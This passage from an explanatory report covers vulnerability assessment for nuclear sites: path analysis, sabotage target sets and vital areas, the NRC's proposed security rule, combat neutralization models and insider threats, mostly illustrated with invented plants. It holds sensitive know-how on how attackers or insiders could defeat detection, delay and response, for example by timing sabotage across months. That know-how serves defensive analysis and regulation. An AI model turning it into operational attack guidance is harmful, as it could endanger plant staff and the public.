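The better west door raises P_I on its own route from 0.775 to 0.955, but the site's P_I rises by less than 0.05, because the attackers can use the east door instead. Upgrading both doors to 0.8 works much better. Upgrading them further, to 0.9, adds nothing, because by then the wall is the easiest way into the building.

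PANL helps an analyst see this in advance by calculating, for each element, the lowest P_I on any route through it and the lowest on any route around it. For the west door these are 0.775 and 0.82. If the site needs 0.85, improving the west door alone cannot be enough, and the same is true of every other element in the first three layers.

A faster response affects every route. If the guards could arrive in time after an alarm at the controlled room, and its door and wall each had a 0.5 chance of detecting the attackers, the score would rise to 0.89 without any new sensors. The shared wall could lower the score. If it left the attackers so little to do inside the building that an alarm at the outer doors came too late, only the first two layers would count on that route, and the site's score would fall to 0.55 however good the doors were.

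An analyst therefore needs to see the nearly weakest routes as well. Hall's program kept every route within a chosen margin of the minimum, because all of them might interest someone responsible for the whole site. SAVI's list of ten routes can be too short. In the invented example, routes that differ only in their last few barriers have the same P_I, so the weakest combination would fill four of the ten places and the next weakest another four, leaving two for the eight routes that score 0.82.

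### Attackers who don't know the weakest route

The path codes assume that attackers have complete knowledge. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (2023), Ozkutuk and Chirayath of Texas A&M University tested how much that assumption matters. They used the Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Their site was an imaginary research institute whose guards took an average of 700 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 30 percent.

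They ran 100,000 simulations. In each one, the program chose a route to suit the attackers' strategy, drew the detection probabilities at random, found the critical detection point and calculated P_I. In some simulations, an insider had also disabled sensors, barriers or both. The table gives the averages when the detection probabilities came from a normal distribution.

| Attackers' strategy | P_I without an insider | P_I with sensors and barriers disabled |
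|---|---|---|
| Random route | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Rushing, without regard to detection | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Covert, without regard to delay | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Covert and rushing combined, with good knowledge of the site | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Most vulnerable path, with complete knowledge | 0.83 | 0.73 |

At this site, assuming that the attacker had complete knowledge lowered P_I by only 0.03, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.06 in the results. The insider lowered P_I more, and disabling barriers lowered it more than disabling sensors. Drawing the detection probabilities from a Poisson or a uniform distribution instead hardly changed the averages.

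Ozkutuk and Chirayath also compared P_I with the cost of the detection equipment, using suppliers' prices multiplied by five to allow for nuclear-grade quality. Equipment worth about $19,000 could give a P_I of 0.98, while equipment worth $28,000 could give 0.98 or only 0.6. The comparison used five points picked from the results, so the figures are only illustrative. But the principle of timely detection would predict the lack of a simple relationship, since a sensor beyond the critical detection point adds to the cost without raising P_I.

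Ozkutuk (2023), in a master's thesis of the same title, argues that evaluators should look at the low end of the P_I distribution instead of its average. If the results for the most vulnerable path follow a bell curve, about one in twenty would fall below 0.73. *Stochastic Multi Path Vulnerability Assessment*, which uses the same five strategies, found that P_I varied more when the critical detection point could move from run to run than when it stayed fixed.

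*Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach*, an earlier Texas A&M study of an institute with the same name, got a different ranking. Rushing gave the lowest P_I of all the strategies because the site's protection was unbalanced. The study concluded that the critical detection point may not be a suitable basis for analysing every site. The software that came out of this work nevertheless uses the critical detection point to find the most vulnerable path (Setiawan, Chirayath and Kitcher, *MAPPS*, 2019).

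A path code that uses fixed times can pick the wrong route as the weakest. In a hypothetical example, route A has a sensor that detects 80 percent of intruders and leaves the guards a few seconds to spare, while route B's sensor detects 70 percent and leaves them ten minutes. With fixed times, the probability of interruption (P_I) is 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B, so the code reports B as the weaker route. But if the guards' times vary and they arrive in time on A after only two in three detections, its P_I is 0.53, and A is the weaker route. SAVI shows the time to spare for each of the ten routes it lists, so a careful analyst might notice the problem, but only if A is on the list.

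### Distance, data and missing routes

The course's diagram treats each area as equally wide everywhere, although one gate may be much closer than another to the building's nearest door. At the course's running speed of 4 metres a second, crossing 50 metres takes about 12 seconds and crossing 400 metres takes 100. An analyst who enters an average distance can therefore miss a short route. Sandia National Laboratories advised SAVI's users to start with the shortest distance across each area, then enter the true distances for the weakest routes and check whether they still ranked among the ten weakest.

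In Sandia National Laboratories' *PathTrace* software, the analyst draws barriers and sensor coverage on an aerial image or a floor plan. The software then finds the quickest, stealthiest and most vulnerable routes, and draws an adversary sequence diagram for each.

Other researchers are extending these methods to three dimensions. *A 3D Most Vulnerable Path Search Method for Physical Protection Systems* (2025) argues that established methods mostly work in one or two dimensions, while threats from the air and underwater are growing. Older codes partly addressed this. SAVI, for example, could include a helicopter flight that skips the outer layers. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, January 2026) describes a detailed virtual model of a nuclear plant for testing robots, computer security and physical protection, though its three-dimensional intrusion simulation is still in development.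 *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Physical Protection Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Ozkutuk, 2025) extends the Monte Carlo method to a newer type of plant.

A more accurate model of a site's layout can't correct poor values for its sensors and barriers. PANL and SAVI come with reference values for common sensors and barriers, some from field tests and some from engineering judgement. These values assume that alarm links work and that staff follow procedures. The course text says analysts must use values from their own site. Sandia considered the probability of interruption (P_I) realistic for ranking routes, but accepted it as an absolute measure only after tests at the site had confirmed it. It also warned that very high scores on every route probably mean that someone entered unrealistic values.

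Software cannot find a route that the analyst left off the diagram, or a way of attacking a door that nobody listed, so the site's weakest route may be weaker than any in the output.

### From a route to a plan of attack

A route describes the barriers that attackers cross and how they cross them. A plan of attack, which analysts call a scenario, also covers what each attacker does at each moment, who waits for whom, and how the group carries its equipment. It can include an accomplice on the staff or an attempt to draw some guards away. Analysts can calculate P_I early in a design, when they know little more than the layout, but they usually need the site's security plans and procedures to write a scenario.

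Analysts often build scenarios by adding detail to the weakest routes, then use simulations or exercises to estimate P_E directly. For teaching, the course instead multiplies a route's P_I by a P_N from a crude model of the fight, a method described in its own slides as "now-discredited". The route with the lowest P_I need not have the lowest P_E, because attackers could do better on a route with a slightly higher P_I if the guards would have to fight there from a poor position.

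NRC material describes three government computer programs for this work. PathTrace finds the routes, Scribe3D lets experts talk through a scenario on a three-dimensional model of the site, and Dante simulates the combat. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) has also linked simulated attacks to a model of how risk at the plant develops over time. One aim is to find where cautious assumptions have made security unnecessarily expensive. The path codes contain several such assumptions, including all-knowing attackers and the shortest delay at every barrier. Relaxing them could save money, but they also provide some margin for errors in the figures and for routes missing from the model.

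## Which equipment and rooms must be defended?

Every route on an adversary sequence diagram ends at a target, so analysts need a list of targets before they can score any route. For theft, the list is fairly easy to make, because thieves have to go to the material. It sits in known vaults, process lines and storage rooms, and the owner's records show how much each one holds.

Sabotage targets are harder to find. Attackers can make a reactor's fuel overheat without going near it, by wrecking pumps, cables or power supplies. Reactors also have backup equipment, so losing one item often does no harm. Most targets are therefore combinations of equipment, which analysts have to work out from the ways the plant can fail.

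### Fault trees and target sets

Analysts work this out with a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. The accident goes at the top, and below each event are the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins them if any one is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all of them must happen together.

Take an invented plant with two cooling pumps, A and B, either of which can cool the reactor alone. The pumps run on electricity from the grid, or from a diesel generator if the grid fails. Cooling fails if both pumps are lost, or if both sources of power are lost:

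cooling fails = (A AND B) OR (grid AND diesel)

Attackers could destroy any combination of the four items, including none of them, which makes 16 possibilities. Seven of these stop the cooling, but only two, {A, B} and {grid, diesel}, include no unnecessary damage. These two are the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event at the top.

A target set is a minimal cut set for a particular accident. The NRC currently defines it as the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage, or drain the spent fuel pool and expose the fuel, unless operators took extraordinary action. NRC inspectors check how plants identify their target sets.

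*National Approach to VAI and Target Set Identification*, a joint NRC and Energy Department presentation by Osborn, Sandoval and Prasad, suggests that security analysts can borrow much of the tree from a plant's safety studies. But they can't borrow the probabilities. If two pumps each fail one time in a hundred, independently, a safety engineer can expect to lose both only one time in ten thousand, but saboteurs can wreck both on the same night. For the same reason, analysts have to put back any failure that the safety study left out as too rare to matter.

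Target sets also affect whether guards arrive in time, because an attack succeeds only when the last item in the set is lost. Suppose that, after the first useful alarm, attackers at the invented plant need 120 seconds to reach and wreck pump A, 60 seconds to move on to pump B and 120 seconds to wreck it. Guards who respond in 240 seconds would interrupt a group that attacked the pumps one after the other, since that takes 300 seconds. If the attackers split into two groups and attacked both pumps at once, they would finish in 180 seconds, before the guards arrived. The size of the force in the design basis threat therefore affects P_I as well as the outcome of the fight.

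### From equipment to rooms

Attackers must destroy everything in a target set, so defenders need to save only one item from each set. At the invented plant, it is enough to defend one pump (A or B) and one power supply (the grid or the diesel), which gives four possible pairs. Defending all four items would also work, but it would cost more.

Guards and locks protect places, so analysts also have to work out which rooms to defend. A vital area is a place that holds equipment or material the plant must protect against sabotage. Sandia's 1978 paper *Fault tree analysis for vital area identification* used fault trees to find the acts of sabotage that could cause a serious release, the areas where someone could commit them, and the areas a plant must protect to prevent a release. *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (Varnado and Ortiz, 1979), a report for the NRC, set out the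 approach. The commission was then reviewing new security plans from every power station. *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reports that Sandia and Los Alamos had analysed about 30 plants. The laboratories eventually analysed every plant, according to Varnado's *Vital Area Identification for Nuclear Facilities*.

Sandia later turned the method into a course for trainees, Sandia (2005), and a general procedure, *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005). It runs roughly as follows:

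1. List the radioactive material on the site, and ask whether attackers could scatter any of it directly, for example with explosives. If they could, the place that holds it is a target in itself.
2. For the rest, build a sabotage fault tree from the plant's safety analysis.
3. Replace each act of sabotage with the room or rooms from which someone could carry it out.
4. Turn the tree into its opposite by swapping the AND and OR gates, and by replacing "attackers reach this room" with "guards protect this room". The new tree shows how to prevent the accident.
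5. Find the smallest groups of rooms that satisfy the new tree, and choose one.

For the invented plant, step 4 gives:

cooling survives = (A OR B) AND (grid OR diesel)

Multiplying this out gives the same four choices as before. With ten separate pairs of equipment instead of two, there would be 1,024 choices, so analysts of real plants need a computer. They choose a group of rooms based on how well guards could defend it, what that would cost, and how much it would hamper the staff. For example, a heavily locked door in front of a pump slows an operator who has to reach the pump in an emergency.

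The choices depend on which items share a room.

| Layout of the invented plant | Rooms attackers must reach | Smallest groups of rooms to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Four items in four rooms | Both pump rooms, or both power rooms | Either pump room with either power room (four choices) |
| Pump B and the diesel share a room | The shared room, plus either of the other two | The shared room alone, or the other two together |
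| Pumps A and B share a room | The pump room alone, or both power rooms | The pump room with either power room (two choices) |
| Pump A shares with the grid supply, and pump B with the diesel | Both rooms | Either room |

Putting two items in the same room helps the defenders if the items belong to different target sets, because defending that room keeps attackers from completing either set, but it helps the attackers if the items belong to the same set, because they can stop the cooling by sabotaging one room. In the third layout, a single fire could also destroy both pumps.

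In *Vital area identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission nuclear power reactor licensees*, Sandia adapted the method for existing plants and new designs. The international equivalent is the IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), which replaced the agency's shorter *Identification of Vital Areas at Nuclear Facilities* (2013). The NRC advises plants in a regulatory guide, and announced a revision of it in the notice *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). The public can read the notice but not the guide, which the NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)* lists as restricted security-related information. The secrecy is reasonable, since a plant's target sets amount to a list of what to destroy. As a result, outsiders can check the method but not how well any plant has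 applied it.

### What the analysis can miss

A fault tree is only as accurate as its authors' knowledge of the plant. In the invented plant, the tree assumed that either power source could run either pump. Suppose the diesel is actually wired only to pump B and the grid only to pump A, but nobody has updated the drawings. Each pump then needs its own supply, and the true target sets are {A, B}, {A, diesel}, {B, grid} and {grid, diesel}. Only two of the four choices that looked safe still work: defending pump A and the grid supply, or defending pump B and the diesel. If the guards defended pump A and the diesel, attackers could destroy pump B and the grid supply. Pump A would then have no power, and the diesel would have no working pump to run. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, so analysts have to walk through the plant and check the wiring.

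A computer attack can disable equipment without anyone entering the room that houses it. If an intruder on the plant's network can stop the diesel, guards outside its door can't prevent it, and the only physical task left is to cut the grid supply. The security rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in June would require licensees to consider cyberattacks when they identify target sets. An analyst could do this by adding the network as another place from which someone can disable the diesel, but would then have to find everything that network reaches.

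A tree with reactor core damage as its top event leaves out spent fuel, because the storage pool is outside the reactor. The pool needs its own tree, and the NRC's current definition of a target set includes it for this reason. The method also leaves out sabotage that releases no radiation, although a company would still care about it. An attack on fresh fuel at the Surry power station in Virginia had consequences even though it touched no area the plant had to treat as vital.

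Leaving out operator recovery makes a plant look weaker than it is. In *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, Cohn, Sandt and colleagues object that the method assumes core damage is about to begin once attackers wreck a vital area, and does not follow what happens next. A reactor that loses its cooling may give the operators hours to restore it. Cohn and colleagues work on linking the attack to a model of how the plant behaves afterwards.

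Target sets can include operator actions, which partly answers the objection. Suppose that the staff of the invented plant keep a portable, engine-driven pump in a shed and can connect it if everything else fails. The target sets become {A, B, portable pump} and {grid, diesel, portable pump}. Attackers now have to destroy three items instead of two, and defending the portable pump alone would be enough to stop them from completing either set. This would save a lot of money, but the plant's whole defence would then depend on a few people connecting the pump during or after an armed attack.

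The NRC's proposed rule therefore sets conditions for counting such an action. The operators must have enough time, tolerable working conditions, approved procedures and up-to-date training. Their equipment must be ready and set aside for the purpose, and the attackers must be unable to interfere. The last condition is probably the hardest to show, because it depends on the guards or the police having regained control of the area.

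### Achievable target sets

The same proposal would change which target sets a plant has to defend. It introduces the "achievable target set", which has to meet three conditions:

- The attackers in the design basis threat are capable of destroying or disabling everything in it.
- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, nobody can repair the situation before a release of radiation exceeds a set dose.
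- Its loss leads irreversibly to such a release.

What a licensee has to do then depends on what its analysis shows.

| Result of the analysis | Does it rely on people or guards acting? | Consequence for the licensee |
|---|---|---|
| No achievable target sets | No | Exempt from the rest of the main reactor security rule, though other rules, such as those on computer security and staff screening, apply where relevant |
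| No achievable target sets | Yes | Must follow the rule, but can limit its security programme to ensuring that those actions happen when needed |
| At least one achievable target set | Either | Must follow the rule in full |

The "actions" in the table include repairs by operators, detection of intruders and armed response. A small reactor might get the first result if natural air flow would keep cooling it whatever attackers did to its equipment. The invented plant might get the second if its operators could connect the portable pump in time, but it would then have to protect the pump and the people who use it. The proposal also says that licensees identifying target sets must not assume that their guards succeed, except in causing delay. It is not obvious from the text how this fits with counting armed response as an action.

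The proposed rule's larger change is its use of a dose limit. Current rules require a reactor's security programme to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposed rule would require it to prevent a release, from any source, that exceeds the dose limits in the NRC's licensing rules. For large reactors, the main limit is 25 rem (0.25 sievert) over two hours to someone standing at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone around the reactor that the company controls. An old article in Los Alamos Science, the laboratory's magazine, already defines radiological sabotage by much the same limit, 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid over two hours, and explains that the rules were meant to protect the public, not the power station.

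The NRC's main reason for the change is that "core damage" has no clear meaning for some new designs, such as reactors whose fuel is a molten salt from the start. The commission also wants to cut costs, following a presidential order of May 2025 that told it to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and respond to credible risks. It says existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage and need not change anything. Reactors licensed under a newer set of NRC rules can already use a similar approach, and the NRC asked the public whether the change would give future licensees anything that this option does not.

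The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger security at reactors, objected on the day of the announcement. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the rule's "clear objective" is "simply to save reactor owners money". The group's main complaint about the dose limit is that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that caused severe damage and a larger release of radioactive material than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Lyman calls accepting this the height of irresponsibility.

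The comparison with Three Mile Island is fair with respect to the 25 rem limit. Part of the core melted in that accident, but the government estimated that the highest dose at the site boundary was below 0.1 rem, so an attack could release far more than the accident did and stay under the limit. The NRC's assurance about existing reactors only partly answers the point, because their owners could adopt the new objective. The NRC expects the alternatives to suit mainly new designs, and the owner of a large existing reactor would probably find it hard to show that a melted core would stay contained while attackers were loose on the site. An owner who could show this, though, would not have to stop attackers from destroying the core.

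The disagreement is partly about how far to trust dose calculations. Preventing core damage stops the accident early, so an error in estimating how much radiation would escape doesn't matter much. Whether a plant meets a dose limit depends on the containment building, the weather and the distance to the fence, and a plant that passes narrowly might fail if the estimate were wrong. This is a strong reason to keep the old objective for reactors where it makes sense, but a weaker one for a small reactor with so little radioactive material that no attack could bring the dose near the limit.

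In February 2026, NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed 23 November as the publication date for the final security rule. The security rule was still a proposal on 28 October, when a licensing rule became the first major change to reactor regulations to be finalized under the president's order, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026).

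## If the guards arrive in time, will they win?

Guards who arrive in time still have to neutralize the attackers, which means killing them, capturing them, or making them flee. The International Training Course defines the probability of neutralization, P_N, as the fraction of fights the guards win over many fights that start under the same conditions.

Snell's Sandia slides (2014) show that an early alarm is of little use without enough guards. If four guards face seven attackers, P_N is 0.06, so P_E (the product of P_I and P_N) is 0.06 even when interruption is certain. With ten guards, P_N is 0.9. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), a report by Sandia and the NRC, states that P_I is already fairly high at most government sites and operating power stations, while P_N varies more. The estimate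 of P_N therefore usually determines a site's P_E.

### Expert opinion and a simple model

The cheapest way to estimate P_N is to ask an expert. The course text points out that the answer is hard to verify, that different experts may judge different sites by different standards, and that there is no way to tell who is right when two of them disagree.

A simple numerical model costs little more, and gives the same result every time for the same inputs. The course introduces the idea with a duel in which a guard and an attacker each toss a coin, and tails means a hit. If both miss, they toss again. The guards lose if only the attacker hits. They win whenever the guard hits, even if the attacker hits too, because the attacker is dead. The guards therefore win half of the rounds, lose a quarter and go to another round in the remaining quarter, so they win two thirds of the duels. The two fighters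 are equally good shots, so the guards' advantage comes entirely from counting a double hit as a win.

A Markov chain extends the duel to groups. It tracks how many people are still fighting on each side and assumes that the chance of each next casualty depends only on those numbers. If everyone is equally likely to score the next hit, then when three guards face two attackers, the next casualty is an attacker three times in five. Working through every sequence of casualties gives the guards a P_N of 0.78. The same rule gives 0.90 for ten guards against seven attackers and 0.06 for four against seven. Both match Snell's figures.

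The course's own program uses three inputs: numbers, weapons and arrival times. The Markov chain shows why all three matter.

| Three guards against two attackers | P_N |
|---|---|
| All three guards are there at the start | 0.78 |
| Two are there, and the third arrives after they have lost | 0.64 |
| They arrive one at a time, each after the last has lost | 0.53 |
| All three are there, but each attacker's fire is twice as effective | 0.52 |

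An early program of this kind was the Brief Adversary Threat Loss Estimator (BATLE), from 1980. Its developers wrote it for the NRC, according to Paulus (1988), in *Neutralization and System Effectiveness*. The Energy Department's ASSESS software later used it to estimate P_N. Analysts could enter each fighter's weapon, posture and exposure, but the course text compares the simulated fight to a battle of the 1700s, in which everyone stands in a line and fires. Byrum and colleagues report that, after several years, the department's headquarters and most of its sites concluded that BATLE was too simple.

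### Tabletops, computer combat and mock attacks

In a tabletop exercise, people who know the site move markers around a map or model and argue about what each side would do. This works well for testing commanders' decisions and finding gaps in a security plan. It works less well for determining who would win a particular fight, because the participants still need an expert, a table of figures or a simple set of rules to decide the outcome.

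Computer simulations represent each fighter and vehicle separately, on a model of the site's terrain. From about 1992, the Energy Department used a series of programs that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had developed for the Army, ending with the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS). People controlled the simulated fighters and vehicles, so a ten-minute attack took at least ten minutes to run, and the result depended on the players. According to the course text, a skilled computer gamer could sometimes beat a better military tactician. After the attacks of September 2001, the official threat grew so large that running simulations this way became impractical.

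Newer programs, such as Sandia's Dante and the commercial products AVERT and Simajin, need no players. For each shot, the program looks up the chance of a hit for that weapon, distance and posture, then draws a random number to decide the result. Byrum and colleagues recommend running each attack several hundred times.

The most expensive method is a force-on-force exercise, in which guards fight a mock attacking team with simulated weapons. A site can stage only a few, so the results can't prove much. If the guards win all three exercises, P_N could still be as low as 0.37 at 95 percent confidence. The IAEA's test for sensors requires 29 successes in a row to show a probability of 0.90. At one mock attack every three years, applying that test to guards would take more than eighty years.

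The course text therefore recommends first testing individual sensors, barriers and guards to get figures for the tabletop exercise. The tabletop comes next, to expose problems before anyone builds a simulation, and the live exercises come last.

### The trouble with multiplying

The formula P_E = P_I × P_N is correct if both factors describe the same attack. With the course's "now-discredited" shortcut, they may not, because P_I comes from a path program and P_N from a separate model of the fight, and a path leaves out most of what decides a fight.

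Suppose a site could be raided by either a small, fast group or a large, heavily equipped one. The small group often finishes before the guards arrive, but usually loses if they catch it. The large group is so slow that the guards nearly always arrive in time, but the guards often lose the fight.

| Figures used | P_I | P_N | P_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast attack | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Heavy attack | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
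| P_I from the fast attack, P_N from the heavy one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| P_I from the heavy attack, P_N from the fast one | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The site defeats each attack 57 percent of the time. An analyst who combined the lower figures would report 0.36, which is the site's score against a group as quick as the small one and as strong as the large one. Nobody may be able to assemble such a group. This error is cautious, but it could lead the owner to hire guards the site doesn't need. Combining the higher figures is worse, because the site would pass a threshold of 0.85 even though it loses to each attack 43 percent of the time.

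Even for a single attack, P_N can depend on which sensor raises the alarm. Suppose that three guards defend a site against two attackers. In half of all attacks, an early alarm lets the guards assemble, and P_N is 0.78. In another 40 percent, the alarm comes late, the guards arrive one at a time, and P_N is 0.53. The rest are never interrupted, so P_I is 0.9. An analyst who assumed that all three guards were in place for every fight would multiply 0.9 by 0.78 and report a P_E of 0.70. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.53, or 0.60.

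Snell deals with this by giving each sensor its own chances of detection, interruption and neutralization. The P_E for the attack is the sum, over all the sensors, of the chance that each is the first to detect the attackers times the chance that the guards then arrive and win. In Snell's example with five sensors, P_E is 0.56. The third sensor is the best of the five, but an alarm there gives the guards only an even chance of arriving in time. A calculation with fixed times would have to count that sensor fully or not at all, giving about 0.77 or 0.37.

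### Judging a whole attack

Analysts now generally estimate P_E from a scenario instead, simulating the attack from the approach to the end of the fight and counting how often the defence succeeds. Byrum and colleagues advise commercial plants to build the chances of detection into the combat simulation. In each run, the program randomly determines whether a sensor detects the attackers, and the guards react only to the alarms that occur. A late alarm therefore leaves fewer guards in place for the fight, so nobody has to estimate P_I and P_N separately. As with routes, they say, analysts should not average results across scenarios, because attackers can choose the one that is best for them.

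Scenario analysis simulates only a handful of attacks in detail, whereas a path program scores every route on the diagram, however crudely. The course's slides say that scenario analysis makes "no attempt to determine worst-case scenario". The result depends on who writes the scenarios. If they overlook a weakness, the score is too high, and if they invent attackers who never make a mistake, it is too low. The course text recommends using experienced military planners, but warns that they may give the attackers capabilities that only an army has.

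### After the attackers reach the equipment

Simulations of an attack on a reactor traditionally end when the attackers reach a target set, even if operators could still restore cooling. Several laboratories have therefore linked these simulations to models of reactor safety. As Osborn explains, the attack simulation determines which systems are lost and when, and the safety model predicts the effect on the reactor.

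Much of this work comes from Idaho National Laboratory, under an Energy Department programme that aims to keep existing reactors affordable. Guards make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at several American plants, according to Christian, Prescott and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of Physical Security Simulation Software Applications in a Dynamic Risk Framework*. They propose a procedure for finding out whether a plant could manage with fewer:

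1. Simulate the present defence against a range of attacks, and treat its performance as adequate.
2. Find the guard post that contributes least across all of them.
3. Remove that post from the model and run the attacks again.
4. Accept the change only if the defence performs about as well as before.

They did not consider using fewer than the ten armed responders that NRC rules require. They also modelled operators using the portable pumps and generators that American plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident. At their imaginary plant, this equipment was very likely to prevent a release of radiation even after a successful attack. *Dynamic risk framework for optimizing the physical security posture*, a paper on the same approach, concludes from four simulated attacks on a hypothetical plant that its owner could "optimize" the number of armed responders and keep the same level of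 protection.

*An Evaluation of The Dynamic Physical Security Risk Assessment Methodology* (Prescott, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes applying the method to an operating American plant, using its real security scenarios and timelines, partly to check whether the imaginary plants had given realistic results. The report omits the plant's results because they are sensitive, so the public evidence that plants could safely cut guards still comes from imaginary plants. According to the report, early studies cast doubt on whether using the post-Fukushima equipment itself is cost-effective, and portable equipment bought specifically for security might be a better choice.

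The multiplication problem can arise again at this stage. Suppose the guards defeat 85 percent of attacks, and operators can restore cooling 80 percent of the time in ordinary emergencies. Treating these as independent gives a 97 percent chance of avoiding damage. But operators are needed only when the guards have lost, and attackers may then still control the area. If the operators could reach the pump in only half of those cases, and restored cooling 80 percent of the time when they did, the chance would be 91 percent. The Idaho method can avoid this error because its risk program, EMRALD, takes the timing of events from each simulated attack and then models what the operators could do in that attack.

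A guard post may seem the least useful because none of the simulated attacks goes past it, but attackers who learned that it had been removed might go that way. Rerunning the old attacks would not reveal this, so analysts have to search for new ones after each removal.

### What evidence supports the simulations?

Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare for analysts to test simulation programs against them. Government reviewers instead accredit each program for particular uses, and a new version may need a new decision. Dante, for example, has only partial accreditation for estimating neutralization, according to Byrum and colleagues. Analysts can check many inputs separately, such as guards' response times and the time it takes to break through a door. These checks are useful evidence, but they do not show that the program combines the inputs correctly when it simulates a fight.

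Running a simulation more times doesn't solve this. If 300 runs give a P_E of 0.85, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 0.04 either way, but the error from a wrong input can be much larger. In the three-against-two example, doubling the effectiveness of the attackers' fire cut P_N from 0.78 to 0.52. More runs would not correct the error of an analyst who had underestimated the attackers. In an illustrative analysis by Byrum and colleagues, the accuracy of the guards' fire alone accounted for about half the variation in P_E. They suggest reporting how confident the analysts are, and give an invented example in which the true P_E has a 50 percent chance of being at least 0.89 and a 95 percent chance of being at least 0.75. A site with that result would probably meet a threshold of 0.85.

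Live exercises are the closest thing to a test of the whole model, and they can expose fatigue or poor training, which simulations represent badly. Some organizations have altered the inputs to their simulations until the results matched their exercises. Byrum and colleagues call this inappropriate. It also means the comparison no longer tests the model, since a model adjusted to fit a few staged fights will match them whether or not it is right. They expect security staff who are used to winning every drill to find a simulated P_E below 1 disconcerting. The simulation may be too harsh or the drills too easy, and finding out which would require a close look at how the drills work.

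## What changes when the attacker is an employee?

In the methods described so far, the attackers start outside the fence, but an employee who turns against the site starts inside it, with a badge. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, nobody noticed the material leaving, which Bunn and Sagan take as a sign that insiders were responsible for those too.

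### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide from 2020, defines an insider as anyone with authorized access to nuclear material, a site or its sensitive information who could commit a crime there or help with one. Insiders have at least one of three advantages: access to rooms, equipment or computer systems; authority over tasks and colleagues; or knowledge of how the site and its defences work. One can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a plant but could issue a false delivery order.

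| Type of insider | What the insider does | What would probably stop the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an attacker without realizing it, for example by clicking a malicious link | Learning what is going on |
| Passive | Gives other attackers information and does nothing more | A high risk of being identified |
| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit, for example to steal material or open a door | Being challenged or identified |
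| Active, violent | Will also use force against people | Guards |

The type of insider determines how analysts calculate the score. A non-violent insider gives up when confronted, so the International Training Course sets P_N at 1, and the score then depends on detection. Analysts treat the response to a violent insider much like the response to an outsider. A passive insider seldom leaves anything to detect, but their help doesn't lower the score any further because path programs already model attackers as knowing everything about the site.

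### Why the timeline breaks

In the pump example, P_I against outsiders is 0.64. An employee who may enter every room reaches the pump without setting off an alarm and needs only 20 seconds to destroy it. The guards still need 120 seconds to respond, so P_I is zero.

Insiders can also choose their moment, such as a maintenance shutdown or an evacuation, and spread the act over months. At the invented plant whose cooling can run on either the grid or a diesel generator, an employee could damage the diesel in March and cut the grid supply in June. Analysts then have no continuous attack to compare with the response force time, and the IAEA accepts that a path or timeline may not be relevant to an insider. The plant's best protection would be a test of the diesel in April, which could reveal the damage before the grid supply is cut.

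Something like the first half of this may have happened at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012. Bunn and Sagan report that the oil system of an emergency diesel generator contained engine coolant, which would have made the generator fail when needed. The plant was shut down at the time, and the company's investigation found "evidence of potential tampering".

### Insiders who help outsiders

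The Sandia course uses two analyses, one for insiders working with outsiders and one for insiders acting alone. For the first, analysts keep the outsider model and change its detection, delay or response figures to reflect what the insider could do. This method gives the following results for the pump example.

| The insider's contribution | P_I |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Leaves the inner door open | 0.64 |
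| Silences the outer-door alarm | 0.10 |
| Delays the guards by two minutes | 0.10 |
| Leaves the inner door open and delays the guards by 30 seconds | 0.10 |

The open inner door does no harm by itself, because the attackers still have 140 seconds of work left after the alarm at the outer door. If the guards are also delayed briefly, that alarm becomes useless. An analyst who tested one change at a time would miss this combination.

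A guard who changes sides also affects the fight. In the simple model of three guards against two attackers, P_N falls from 0.78 to 0.23 if one of the guards joins the attackers. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts. They also describe how officials strengthened the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's security against outside attack after she received death threats in 1984, and two of her bodyguards then killed her. In an analysis of outside attacks, each added guard improves a site's result, though that guard is also another possible insider.

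### Insiders who act alone

The second analysis has traditionally been manual. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2015), the IAEA based its own insider analysis on a version of VISA, an early manual method. The training course uses worksheets and six steps:

1. Collect information about the site, including its routines, labour relations and security culture.
2. List the targets for theft and for sabotage.
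3. Sort everyone with access into groups with similar access, authority and knowledge. The course reduces 30 kinds of staff and visitors to five groups.
4. Work out what each group would have to do to reach each target, and which protective measures it would meet on the way.
5. Estimate the chance of detection at each stage, assuming that the insider chooses the least risky option.
6. Combine the results and look for the weakest pairing of insider and target.

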